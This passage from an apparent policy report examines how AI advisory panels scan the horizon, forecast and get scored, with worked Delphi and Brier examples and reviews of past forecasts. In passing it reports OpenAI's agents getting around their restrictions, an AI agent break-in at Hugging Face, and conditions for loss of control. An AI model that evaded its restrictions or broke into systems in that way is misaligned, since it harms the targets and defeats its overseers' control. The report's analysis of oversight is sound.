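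The General Assembly created no such council. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a loose channel for governments to guide the Panel's administration, and that richer countries strongly opposed it. Pouget and colleagues had warned in 2024 that a UN process led only by scientists might dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every state. They recommended a slow report that governments would help write at the UN and a fast, independent report on the most advanced systems. (Trager contributed to both papers.) There are now two expert-led reports, but no process in which governments commit to the findings. It is too early to tell how much this has reduced the reports' influence.

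### A duty to answer

A government that cannot edit a report can still ignore it, though a duty to respond in writing makes this harder. The British government has such a duty to an older advisory body, the Climate Change Committee. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the committee reports to Parliament on the country's progress by the end of June each year, and ministers must answer its points in Parliament by 15 October. If ministers set a carbon budget, a five-year legal limit on emissions, at a different level from the one the committee recommended, they must publish their reasons.

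Ministers can still reject all of the advice, but they have to do so in public and by a set date, and the committee can hold them to their answer the following year. The duty also gives ministers a document of their own in which to publish objections, so they have less excuse for wanting to insert them in the experts' document.

Neither the UN Panel nor the EU panel has a full equivalent. The AI Office must explain a refusal to request company documents, but it has no general duty to answer the EU panel's opinions. The Commission could add one by amending its own regulation. The Office could have perhaps two months to reply, and could give a confidential version where a public answer would expose trade secrets.

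Requiring all 193 UN member states to reply would produce many courteous responses with little substance. Asking only the countries where frontier developers are based would be more useful, although the United States, which voted against the Panel, would probably decline.

A duty to respond can also affect the advice itself. A panel that wants a high acceptance rate may start to recommend what ministers already planned to do.

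## How horizon scanning works

Horizon scanning is meant to warn ministers in time to prevent harm. Practitioners vary the details, but a full scan has six steps.

1. Gather signals, such as odd results in research papers, incident reports, job adverts, large orders for computer chips and remarks by people who work on frontier models.
2. Remove duplicates. Twenty articles about the same runaway agent are one signal.
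3. Score each item for likelihood and impact, often on a scale of 1 to 5. Members do this alone at first.
4. Discuss the scores, especially where members are far apart, and score again.
5. Publish a short list, with the reasons for each item.
6. Return to the list after a fixed period and record what happened.

The later steps cannot make up for a poor start. Careful scoring would not have revealed the OpenAI incident to a panel that could not see the company's network logs.

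If an advisory body ranks items by multiplying likelihood by impact, a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) ties with an unlikely catastrophe (1 × 5). A government would handle these very differently, so the body should publish both the likelihood and the impact scores.

Without the sixth step, nobody can tell whether the scan works, but it is the easiest step to drop because by then the members are busy with a new list and few people enjoy reviewing their old mistakes.

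### The Delphi method

For the scoring and discussion, many groups use the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed in the 1950s for military questions. Experts answer a questionnaire separately. A facilitator then shows them the spread of answers and the reasons behind them, without names, and asks them to answer again. This usually goes on for two or three rounds, or until the answers stop changing much.

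Suppose five experts rate how likely it is that an AI agent will disable part of a power grid. Their first ratings are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5, with a median of 2. The expert who chose 5 explains that two grid operators have already had near misses. In the second round the ratings are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and the median rises to 3.

Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a Turing Award winner without embarrassment, and lets the winner back down without anyone noticing. Experts may still drift towards the median because they dislike being the odd one out, even anonymously. A narrower spread in the last round could therefore mean that people learned something or merely that they gave in, so the facilitator should publish the final spread and the holdouts' reasons as well as the median. For the UN Panel, this would also partly answer the complaint that its consensus text hides disagreement.

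A Delphi rating differs from a forecast because nobody can show that a 3 out of 5 was wrong. A forecast that others can check needs a probability, a date and an event defined clearly enough that strangers would agree on whether it had happened. Many warnings about AI have only some of these. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, said AI developers believed that the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to The Straits Times. The warning gives a date but no probability, since "could" is consistent with either a 1 percent or a 90 percent chance.

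A Delphi exercise can produce a forecast if the facilitator asks participants for the probability that an event will happen by a set date, rather than for ratings.

### Measuring a scan

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Important developments that the scan listed ÷ all important developments |
| Precision | Listed items that proved important ÷ all listed items |
| Lead time | Date the development became important − date the scan first listed it |
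| Brier score | Average of (forecast probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not |

Suppose a body publishes a list of 15 items, and two years later reviewers name 20 developments that proved important. The list included nine of the 20 and missed 11, so the scan's sensitivity is 9 ÷ 20, or 45 percent. The other six items on the list were false alarms, so its precision is 9 ÷ 15, or 60 percent.

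The body could have raised its sensitivity by publishing a longer list. With 40 items, 14 of which proved important, sensitivity would have been 70 percent but precision only 35 percent. A minister whose staff can investigate ten items a year might prefer the shorter list. Because a body can raise either figure by letting the other fall, it should report both.

Even the nine successes may have come too late to be useful. If their lead times were 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8, 11, 14 and 20 months, the median would be five months. If the government needs a year to change a rule, it would have had enough warning of only two of the 20 developments.

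All these figures depend on who decides what was important and what counts as having listed it. For example, the UN Panel warned in its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations was accumulating. The break-in at Hugging Face became public by the end of that month. A generous reviewer would credit the Panel with a few weeks' lead time, while a stricter one would object that the warning named no particular kind of incident and that researchers had been saying the same thing for years. The body should settle the scoring rules before the outcome is known, and people who did not write the list should apply them.

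The Brier score applies only to forecasts that state probabilities. Suppose a body gives an 80 percent chance that one of a developer's agents will break into another company's systems during 2027, and a 30 percent chance that a court will hold a developer liable for such a break-in by the end of that year. The break-in happens, but no court holds a developer liable by then.

- Break-in: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
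- Court ruling: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09
- Brier score: (0.04 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.065

A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always said 50 percent would score 0.25. (Glenn Brier's original 1950 version gives scores twice as large.) If the court had held the developer liable, the second forecast would have scored 0.49 and the average would have been 0.265, slightly worse than saying 50 percent both times. Two forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster, because one surprise can change the average this much.

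The Brier score is also a poor guide to rare disasters. If one of 50 possible catastrophes happened, a body that had given each of them a zero chance would have a score of 0.02, which looks excellent. But its sensitivity, the share of actual catastrophes it warned of, would be zero. An adviser on catastrophic risk therefore needs to publish both kinds of measure.

### What permanence adds, and what it costs

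A one-off group can complete the first five steps, but it will probably have dissolved before anyone can do the sixth. The best reason to make a scan permanent is that a standing body can keep a record and score it.

A standing body can also update its assessments. By asking members the same question every six months, it can see whether they are becoming more worried and about what, which a single rating can't show. Members who see how their forecasts scored can improve, for instance by noticing that the things they call 90 percent likely happen only two-thirds of the time. Members also build up contacts over time, and an engineer who sees something odd at work is more likely to mention it to a person she has dealt with for three years than to a stranger running a consultation.

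Some of these benefits depend on people staying. The current terms of all members of the EU and UN panels will end before a forecast they make today about 2030 can be checked, so the record of forecasts has to belong to the institution.

Keeping the same members also causes problems. A settled group gets used to certain databases, experts and categories, and it has a good reason to keep them, since results can be compared from year to year only if the questions stay the same. Members may also come to share an assumption without discussing it. For example, if they all believe that danger begins when a company releases a model, they will stop collecting signals about models in internal use.

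Pressure to agree also grows, because members who expect to work together for years have more to lose from a quarrel. A body that has published a view has a reputation to protect, so if it has put the chance of an event at 10 percent, it may find it easier to move to 15 than to 60, even if the evidence justifies 60.

Running several scans can catch some of what a single scan misses, but only if different people run them. Yoshua Bengio is involved in the International AI Safety Report, the UN Panel and the EU panel, so all three could miss the same things.

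The arguments for permanence apply more to a body's records than to its members. A permanent secretariat could keep the old lists, questions and scores, and bring in a partly new group of experts for each scan. This would lose some training and contacts, but every scan would include a few people with no past forecasts to defend.

### How the AI bodies scan

None of the AI bodies below publishes the results of a scan with all six steps. Policy Horizons Canada, a permanent government unit, comes somewhat closer.

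| Body | Method | Frequency | Forecasts that can be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | Survey of experts' concerns | Once, in May 2024 | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Expert review of the evidence | Yearly editions; two key updates in late 2025 | None in the key updates |
| UN Panel | Review of existing research; thematic briefs | Yearly report; briefs when the Panel sees a need | None of its own |
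| Policy Horizons Canada | Staff scanning; ratings by survey | Permanent unit; occasional reports | Partly: rough timings but no probabilities |

The UN's 2024 survey is the most thoroughly documented of these. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, describes it as part of a horizon-scanning exercise. Between 13 and 25 May 2024, 348 experts from 68 countries rated, from 1 to 5, their concern that harm in each of 14 areas would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. UN staff drew up the invitation list from their own and the Advisory Body's networks, and added people from under-represented regions as the answers came in.

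Damage to the information environment, for example through disinformation, ranked highest, with 78 percent concerned or very concerned. The two lowest-ranked areas were unintended actions by autonomous systems, including loss of control (42 percent), and unintended interactions between AI systems (38 percent). Two years later, the UN and EU panels spent much of their time on loss of control.

Calling this a miss would be unfair, because the 18 months ended in November 2025, about six months before OpenAI's agents began getting around their restrictions. A low level of concern is also not a prediction that something will not happen, since "concern" mixes likelihood with impact. An expert who thought loss of control unlikely but disastrous could reasonably have chosen almost any number.

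The written answers were more informative. One in six of the respondents who were very concerned about unintended harms expected AI agents to be among the most surprising or significant influences on risk by 2025. The organisers could have shown this prediction to everyone and asked for new ratings in a second round, but they held only one round, and the Advisory Body completed its work four months later.

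The results also show how much a short list depends on who draws it up. Experts from the UN's Western group, which includes the United States, ranked damage to information first, while those from the rest of the world ranked states' use of AI in armed conflict first. People with experience of training or developing AI were less concerned than others about most of the 14 areas.

A second UN survey, in August 2024, came close to producing forecasts that could be scored. It asked only about benefits, and 121 people from 38 countries replied. According to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, respondents gave the date by which they thought AI was 50 percent likely to have a major impact in areas such as scientific discovery, health, economic growth and progress on the UN's development goals. The body's annex charts how large a benefit they expected within three years but omits the dates.

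The International AI Safety Report has responded to the pace of AI development by publishing more often. Its first edition came out in January 2025. By that autumn, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had concluded that the field was moving too fast for a yearly report (*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*). The report's *First key update* (2025), on capabilities and what they mean for risk, followed on 15 October, and its *Second key update* (2025), on technical safeguards and risk management, came 41 days later.

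The two updates let governments learn of new findings sooner, but they still summarize evidence about the present and recent past. Neither gives the probability that a future development will happen by a given date.

The Advisory Body had recommended a busier schedule for the UN Panel than the one governments chose. It wanted quarterly research digests, mainly on uses of AI for development, and special reports on new risks. It also suggested a "watching brief", with experts watching for signs that the world needed an international AI agency. Possible triggers included the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control, and systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state. Naming triggers in advance is good practice because it makes a later warning harder to explain away.

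The General Assembly left out the quarterly schedule. According to the UN, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may write thematic briefs when it considers them necessary and can update the Assembly up to twice a year. The Assembly met informally on 19 June for a briefing on the Panel (UN, 2026, transcript). The next annual report is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

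The first brief from the UN Scientific Panel on AI reacted to an incident, but it could help with a future scan. In the Panel's press release, Bengio lists three conditions that together could lead to loss of control. An AI agent would need a goal its developers did not intend, enough skill to pursue it, and surroundings that do not stop it. The Panel could track each condition separately and report every six months on whether it was becoming more common.

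Policy Horizons Canada follows more of the six steps. In 2024 it published a list of 35 possible disruptions to Canadian society, with survey ratings of likelihood and impact and an estimate of how soon each might happen. The time estimates let reviewers check later what has happened, but the likelihood ratings are not probabilities, and reviewers would struggle to agree on when one of the items, "Artificial intelligence runs wild", had happened.

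The UN Panel's preliminary report is harder still to check. It sorts possible developments into short, medium and long term without defining the length of each, and it puts self-improving agents in the long-term group. Three months later the EU panel held a special meeting on AI that improves itself, but nobody can tell whether the UN Panel misjudged the timing, because its report gave no dates. The report cites only one source for these trajectories, a 2025 project that drew on 21 foresight sessions and 32 interviews.

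The United Nations report quotes one forecast with a specific date. Outside forecasters gave a figure of about 1.2 percent a year by 2030 for total factor productivity in the United States (how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital). The main text describes this figure as AI's contribution to productivity, but a footnote describes it as overall productivity growth. Anyone checking the forecast in 2031 will need the original study to find out what was being forecast.

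The Panel could produce forecasts of its own with little extra work. Its report cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, and says they will "soon" handle tasks that take programmers days or weeks. METR estimated that an early version of Mythos could complete tasks of about 17 hours. Reaching 40 hours, a working week, would take a little over 1.2 more doublings, so counting from May 2026, "soon" would mean between October 2026 and the end of January 2027. The members could then say how likely they thought each date was. They would also have to choose who measures the result, since METR has doubts about its own longest measurements.

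## Whether standing committees see further ahead

Expert groups that scan or forecast in an organised way often see important developments coming. There is less evidence that they do it better than cheaper methods, and on AI they have mostly erred by expecting too little. None of the studies below compares a standing committee with a temporary one, so whether permanence itself helps is still largely a matter of argument.

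It helps to distinguish whether a body foresaw a development, whether it did better than an alternative such as extending a trend line, and whether anyone acted on its warning. A body could correctly warn of something everyone already expected, and its warning could be ignored through no fault of its own.

### Scans that someone checked later

In 2009 a group of conservation scientists listed 15 little-known issues that might affect the world's wildlife. In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland and colleagues (2019) used the scientific literature and news media to judge how each issue had developed. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged.

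The scan's precision was therefore 33 percent if only the widespread issues count as important, or 73 percent if the moderate ones count too. Either figure is respectable for a list of issues few people had heard of. The conservation scans also flagged microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before either captured public attention.

The review covered only the 15 issues on the list, so it could not measure sensitivity, the share of important issues that the scanners caught in 2009. It also had no comparison group, and a simple count of which keywords were spreading through the journals might have found microplastics too. The organisers were assessing their own work, and in *Conservation issues on the horizon* (Applied Ecologists Blog, 2019) they repeat a suggestion that no grant from Britain's Natural Environment Research Council has ever been more effective than theirs.

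Scans for invasive species are easier to check, because they name a species and a place. In 2014, Helen Roy and colleagues put the quagga mussel, a freshwater shellfish that clogs pipes, at the top of their list of threats to Great Britain. Later that year, biologists found it in a river near Heathrow Airport. This was a clear success, though the mussel had already reached the Netherlands, and one success is little evidence of how many other species on such lists turn up.

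*Trouble on the horizon*, a review of foresight in this field, argues that many of these exercises merely collect near-term information about particular species, whereas true horizon scanning looks for issues that may grow out of political, economic or technological change. The distinction is useful for judging AI bodies because a panel that wanted an impressive record could warn only about developments that are nearly here, and its warnings would be accurate but too late to use.

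Health services have gone furthest in building checks into their scanning. Spain's RedETS network looks for new medical technologies other than drugs. Its staff search the research literature and the biomedical press, a working group and clinicians screen what they find, and a scoring tool sets priorities. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) examined the network's files from 2016 to 2023 and also the full assessments of health technologies to measure how well this process picks out disruptive technologies. The full assessments can reveal technologies that the scanners missed, which the conservation review could not do.

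England's Innovation Observatory scans for new treatments and notifies NICE, the agency that decides which ones are worth paying for. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* traces what happened to the topics the Observatory submitted between April 2017 and October 2021. This tests whether the notifications led to action as well as how good the foresight was, and it is possible only because every notification goes to a named office that has to decide what to do with it.

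AI bodies could copy both designs, but they should expect less lead time than medical bodies get. A new drug spends years in public trials before doctors can prescribe it, while a frontier model can go from an internal experiment to millions of users in months.

### Budget forecasts and the effect of independence

Public finance is the best place to test whether independence affects forecasting, because governments publish forecasts every year and the outcomes are known soon afterwards. Finance ministries have a motive to overestimate growth, since higher expected growth makes tax cuts look affordable. Many countries have responded by creating fiscal councils, independent public bodies that check or produce the government's budget forecasts.

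In 2011, the economist Jeffrey Frankel studied official forecasts from 33 countries and found that governments overestimated their own budget balance by an average of 0.2 percent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 percent two years ahead and 1.5 percent three years ahead. Chile avoided this optimism. Panels of outside experts there supply two of the most important assumptions, the long-run price of copper and the economy's trend growth. In a 2018 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues found that countries with fiscal councils tended to have more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts.

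Some of that difference probably comes from selection. A government willing to let an independent council check its forecasts may already have been more careful, and the council then gets credit for that care. Since 2013 EU law has required euro-area governments to base their budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. This is a fairer test because it includes reluctant governments. But the rule arrived as Europe was recovering from a debt crisis, when optimistic forecasts were more likely to come true anyway. Frankel's figures show how much bias a council could remove, but they don't measure how much councils actually remove.

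Independence helps here because it corrects errors that benefit the forecaster. It would help an AI panel in the same way if a company or a minister wanted a reassuring answer. But most people whose AI forecasts have been scored had no minister to please, and they still underestimated AI.

### A tournament and a survey

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were experts in a relevant field or "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier contests. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had known answers.

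The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened on four tests of AI.

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
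| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On the Olympiad question alone, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3 percent gets a Brier score of about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The experts' forecast of 8.6 percent does hardly better, at about 0.84.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate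 on climate technology. Across all the resolved questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. These results therefore give a government little basis for choosing between experts and skilled generalists, except that the experts' forecasts on AI were less wrong.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

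This result weakens the case for an expensive committee. It suggests that an advisory body should publish a trend line next to its own judgement and explain any difference. It also suggests polling every panel member privately, because much of a group's benefit comes from combining its members' views, which does not require them to meet.

For each kind of risk, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe by 2100. The institute had hoped that this accuracy would show whose views about the distant future deserved more trust, but it did not.

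The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, later collected forecasts from 421 readers of how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. These readers already expected AI to move fast, and half of them thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

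| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
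| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts were much better than the tournament's, though they looked only a year ahead. Two of the starting scores also jumped when OpenAI announced o3, which left less to predict; FrontierMath, for example, went from 2 to 24 percent. The forecasters did well on research and mathematics but badly on revenue, partly because their starting figure was months old. Epoch AI thinks this explains only some of the error, since applying the forecasters' usual growth rates to an up-to-date figure would still have produced a forecast of about $19 billion.

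For governments, the errors about danger matter more. Forecasters underestimated models' hacking skill by 20 percentage points. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also reach that rating by giving non-experts meaningful help in creating such weapons, and these forecasters wrongly doubted that models could do so.

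Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, which matches the tournament's result. A panel therefore cannot settle its long-range disagreements by checking who scored best last year.

### A panel that answers every month

The institute's newer project is closer to a standing body. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel (LEAP) surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public each month about what they expect from AI. It has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. It does not advise any government, but it surveys the same people repeatedly, so the institute can see who changes their mind and when. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says this could help distinguish real changes of view from noise and show which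 experts respond best to new evidence.

Few of LEAP's questions have reached their deadlines, but some of what its forecasters thought unlikely has already happened. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 20.4 percent and the median superforecaster at 20.5 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. About a year later, one of OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids, according to Metz (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems*.

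The official score may be quite different. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognises the solution, and its rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. The question therefore cannot resolve as "yes" before late 2028. The institute took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution to a Millennium problem, and a similar delay would make the answer for 2030 "no".

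Dan Mayland, the superforecaster the institute interviewed, had read these rules closely. He gave 2 percent for 2027 because of the two-year wait, and 40 percent for 2030, about twice the panel's median. His 2 percent will probably earn an excellent score, even though AI solved a problem in 2026. A minister who saw only the 2 percent would have drawn the wrong conclusion. A body that publishes probabilities should therefore put the resolution rule next to them.

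The panel's forecast of how long a task AI can complete went out of date much faster. LEAP used METR's measure for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, whereas the 17-hour estimate for Mythos uses 50 percent. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos, which meant that the record had covered more than four-fifths of the rise experts expected by the end of the year in 18 days.

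Part of that jump reflected a delay in measuring a model that already existed. Someone who had seen Anthropic's internal tests in April could have made a better forecast without special forecasting skill. For questions about the next few months, access to unpublished results may improve a panel's foresight more than choosing better members would.

The spring survey also repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose by 0.39 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. It is too early to tell from LEAP whether either group was right.

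In May and June the panel considered whether the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance by 2030, and experts gave 25 percent by 2028. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June, the American government issued its export-control directive on two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the directive did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. The forecasters may still prove right on the question as worded, but many of them would surely have been surprised by that week's news.

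The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the most recent results, from a survey that closed on 7 July. The survey deals mainly with benefits over decades, such as life expectancy in 2100. The panel's forecast of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI can be tested sooner. Those losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

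Tournaments and panels don't test whether people can identify which events are worth considering, because the organisers write the questions. Someone asked to estimate the probability of a break-in by an AI agent, however accurate their answer, has already been given the idea. Horizon scanners have to think of such possibilities themselves, and only the reviews of old scans test how well they do so.

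### How fast the dates move

Surveys of AI researchers have shifted towards earlier dates for human-level AI over the past decade, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. A steady drift in one direction suggests that forecasters are updating too slowly, because if they know from experience that the next survey will bring earlier dates, they should already have moved theirs.

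The clearest recent example is the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes dated forecasts every few months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), director Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had moved only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident.

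In August, even the most aggressive version of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. Twelve weeks later they changed their minds. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used these figures to calculate that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

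| Milestone | Forecast in August 2026 | Forecast on 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest: 50% before 2029 | All authors: likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI that beats top experts at virtually everything | – | 35–65% before 2028 |

A result that a model rates at under 4 percent sometimes happens by chance, but the paper concludes that something was wrong with the model. It finds no firm explanation. Its methods still give central dates for the first milestone that differ by more than a year, from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

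An advisory body has good reasons to be careful with this revision. The revision's largest single source was the METR report, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to reach their estimate. It also quotes an Anthropic co-founder who agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". Critics also question how far METR can check a company whose cooperation it depends on.

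Other evidence points to slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than in tests. He finds that the length of task AI could manage inside OpenAI at 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than the best-known forecasts implied. His argument covers little of Anthropic's experience, as the company has not released data of the same quality. Both sides could therefore be right about the companies they have looked at.

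LEAP's experts gave an even later forecast. In the spring, most of them expected AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at office work to arrive this century, with a median date of 2050. They answered before METR's report and used a different definition, but the definition alone can't explain a gap of more than 20 years. A committee would do better to publish both views and name the evidence that would change each side's mind than to pick a date in the middle that hardly anyone believes. The first evidence to name is the redacted pages, which the EU Scientific Panel could try to obtain through the AI Office.

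The episode does support keeping a permanent record. The project had written down its August forecast with a probability, so everyone could see in November how unexpected the result was.

### AI as the alternative

Until recently, the main alternative to a committee was a team of superforecasters, whom the organisers of forecasting tournaments picked for their past accuracy. A 2015 study of these tournaments by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This is the clearest evidence that some people see further ahead than others. Neither the UN nor the EU lists past forecasting accuracy among its grounds for appointing a panel member.

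AI systems are now about as good as professional forecasters at ordinary forecasting questions. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In another contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had been 20 points a year earlier. A team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than the best ten. Adding weak forecasters to a group can therefore lower its accuracy, which governments might consider when they allocate committee seats by nationality.

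AI systems are less proven on the questions that ministers most need to answer, which are conditional on choices the government has not yet made. An example is "If we require tests before release, will there be fewer break-ins?", whereas "Will a court hold a developer liable in 2027?" is an ordinary forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, and that people who study this still rate them below the best superforecasters. A committee can leave ordinary forecasts to software, at very little cost, and spend its meetings on conditional questions.

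### Warnings that nobody used

In September 2019, three months before the first known cases of COVID-19, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board published its first annual report, *A World at Risk*. The World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up the board as a standing body the year before. The report warned that a fast-moving respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 percent of the world economy, and that the world was not prepared.

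The board was right about the kind of disaster and about the lack of preparation. But it gave no date or probability, and many specialists had said similar things for years, so it had little advantage over them. Three months was also too short for any government to rebuild its stockpiles. The board's review of older advice is more damaging evidence. Governments had had years to act on the recommendations that earlier panels made after the 2009 flu pandemic and the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, but the board found that they had carried out many of them poorly or not at all.

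Stories like this one make ignoring experts look foolish, partly because people forget the warnings that did not come true. In 1976 the American government acted on its advisers' fears and vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never arrived. A minister who hears ten warnings a year cannot respond to each one as if it were the next COVID-19. This is another reason for an advisory body to publish its false alarms, because a minister who knows, for example, that six in ten of its past warnings came true can decide how much to spend on the next one.

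Warnings sometimes fail because no one is responsible for them. Britain has done horizon scanning for more than 20 years, but *Anticipatory governance for newcomers*, a comparison of four countries, describes the work as fragmented, with departments that keep to themselves and an administration that undervalues preparing for the future. One central scanning project lasted only about two years, plus a year of evaluation.

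Conservation has a milder version of the same problem. Researchers agreed on 100 priority questions for protecting biodiversity. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* found that some questions experts considered highly relevant, including several on rivers and lakes, had attracted few review articles over the next decade. The horizon scans look better on this measure. By the time of the review, 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the 2009 issues and more involved in them. The scans may not account for all of this change, because an organisation could have learned about an issue such as microplastics from the television news.

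### A comparison that someone could run

A fair test of permanence would assign experts to groups at random, which would avoid the selection problem in the fiscal evidence. Organisers could recruit 270 people, fewer than LEAP already has, and hold four rounds, six months apart. In each round, nine groups of ten people would forecast the same 40 events for the following six months.

- Three standing groups keep the same members throughout, and see all their old forecasts and scores.
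- Three groups have new members every round, but receive the standing groups' records.
- Three groups have new members every round and no records.

Comparing the standing groups with the new groups that have records would show the effect of keeping the same people, and comparing the two kinds of new group would show the effect of the records. In the first round no group has records, so the three kinds of group are identical, and the differences in their scores indicate how much scores vary by luck.

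Members should write down a private forecast before each discussion, so that the organisers can tell whether the discussion improved on the median of those forecasts. The organisers should also compare the groups' forecasts with those from a trend line and an AI forecaster on the same questions. To test the part of foresight that set questions don't cover, each group should list ten developments that it thinks officials have overlooked. Outsiders would judge the lists two years later without knowing which group wrote which.

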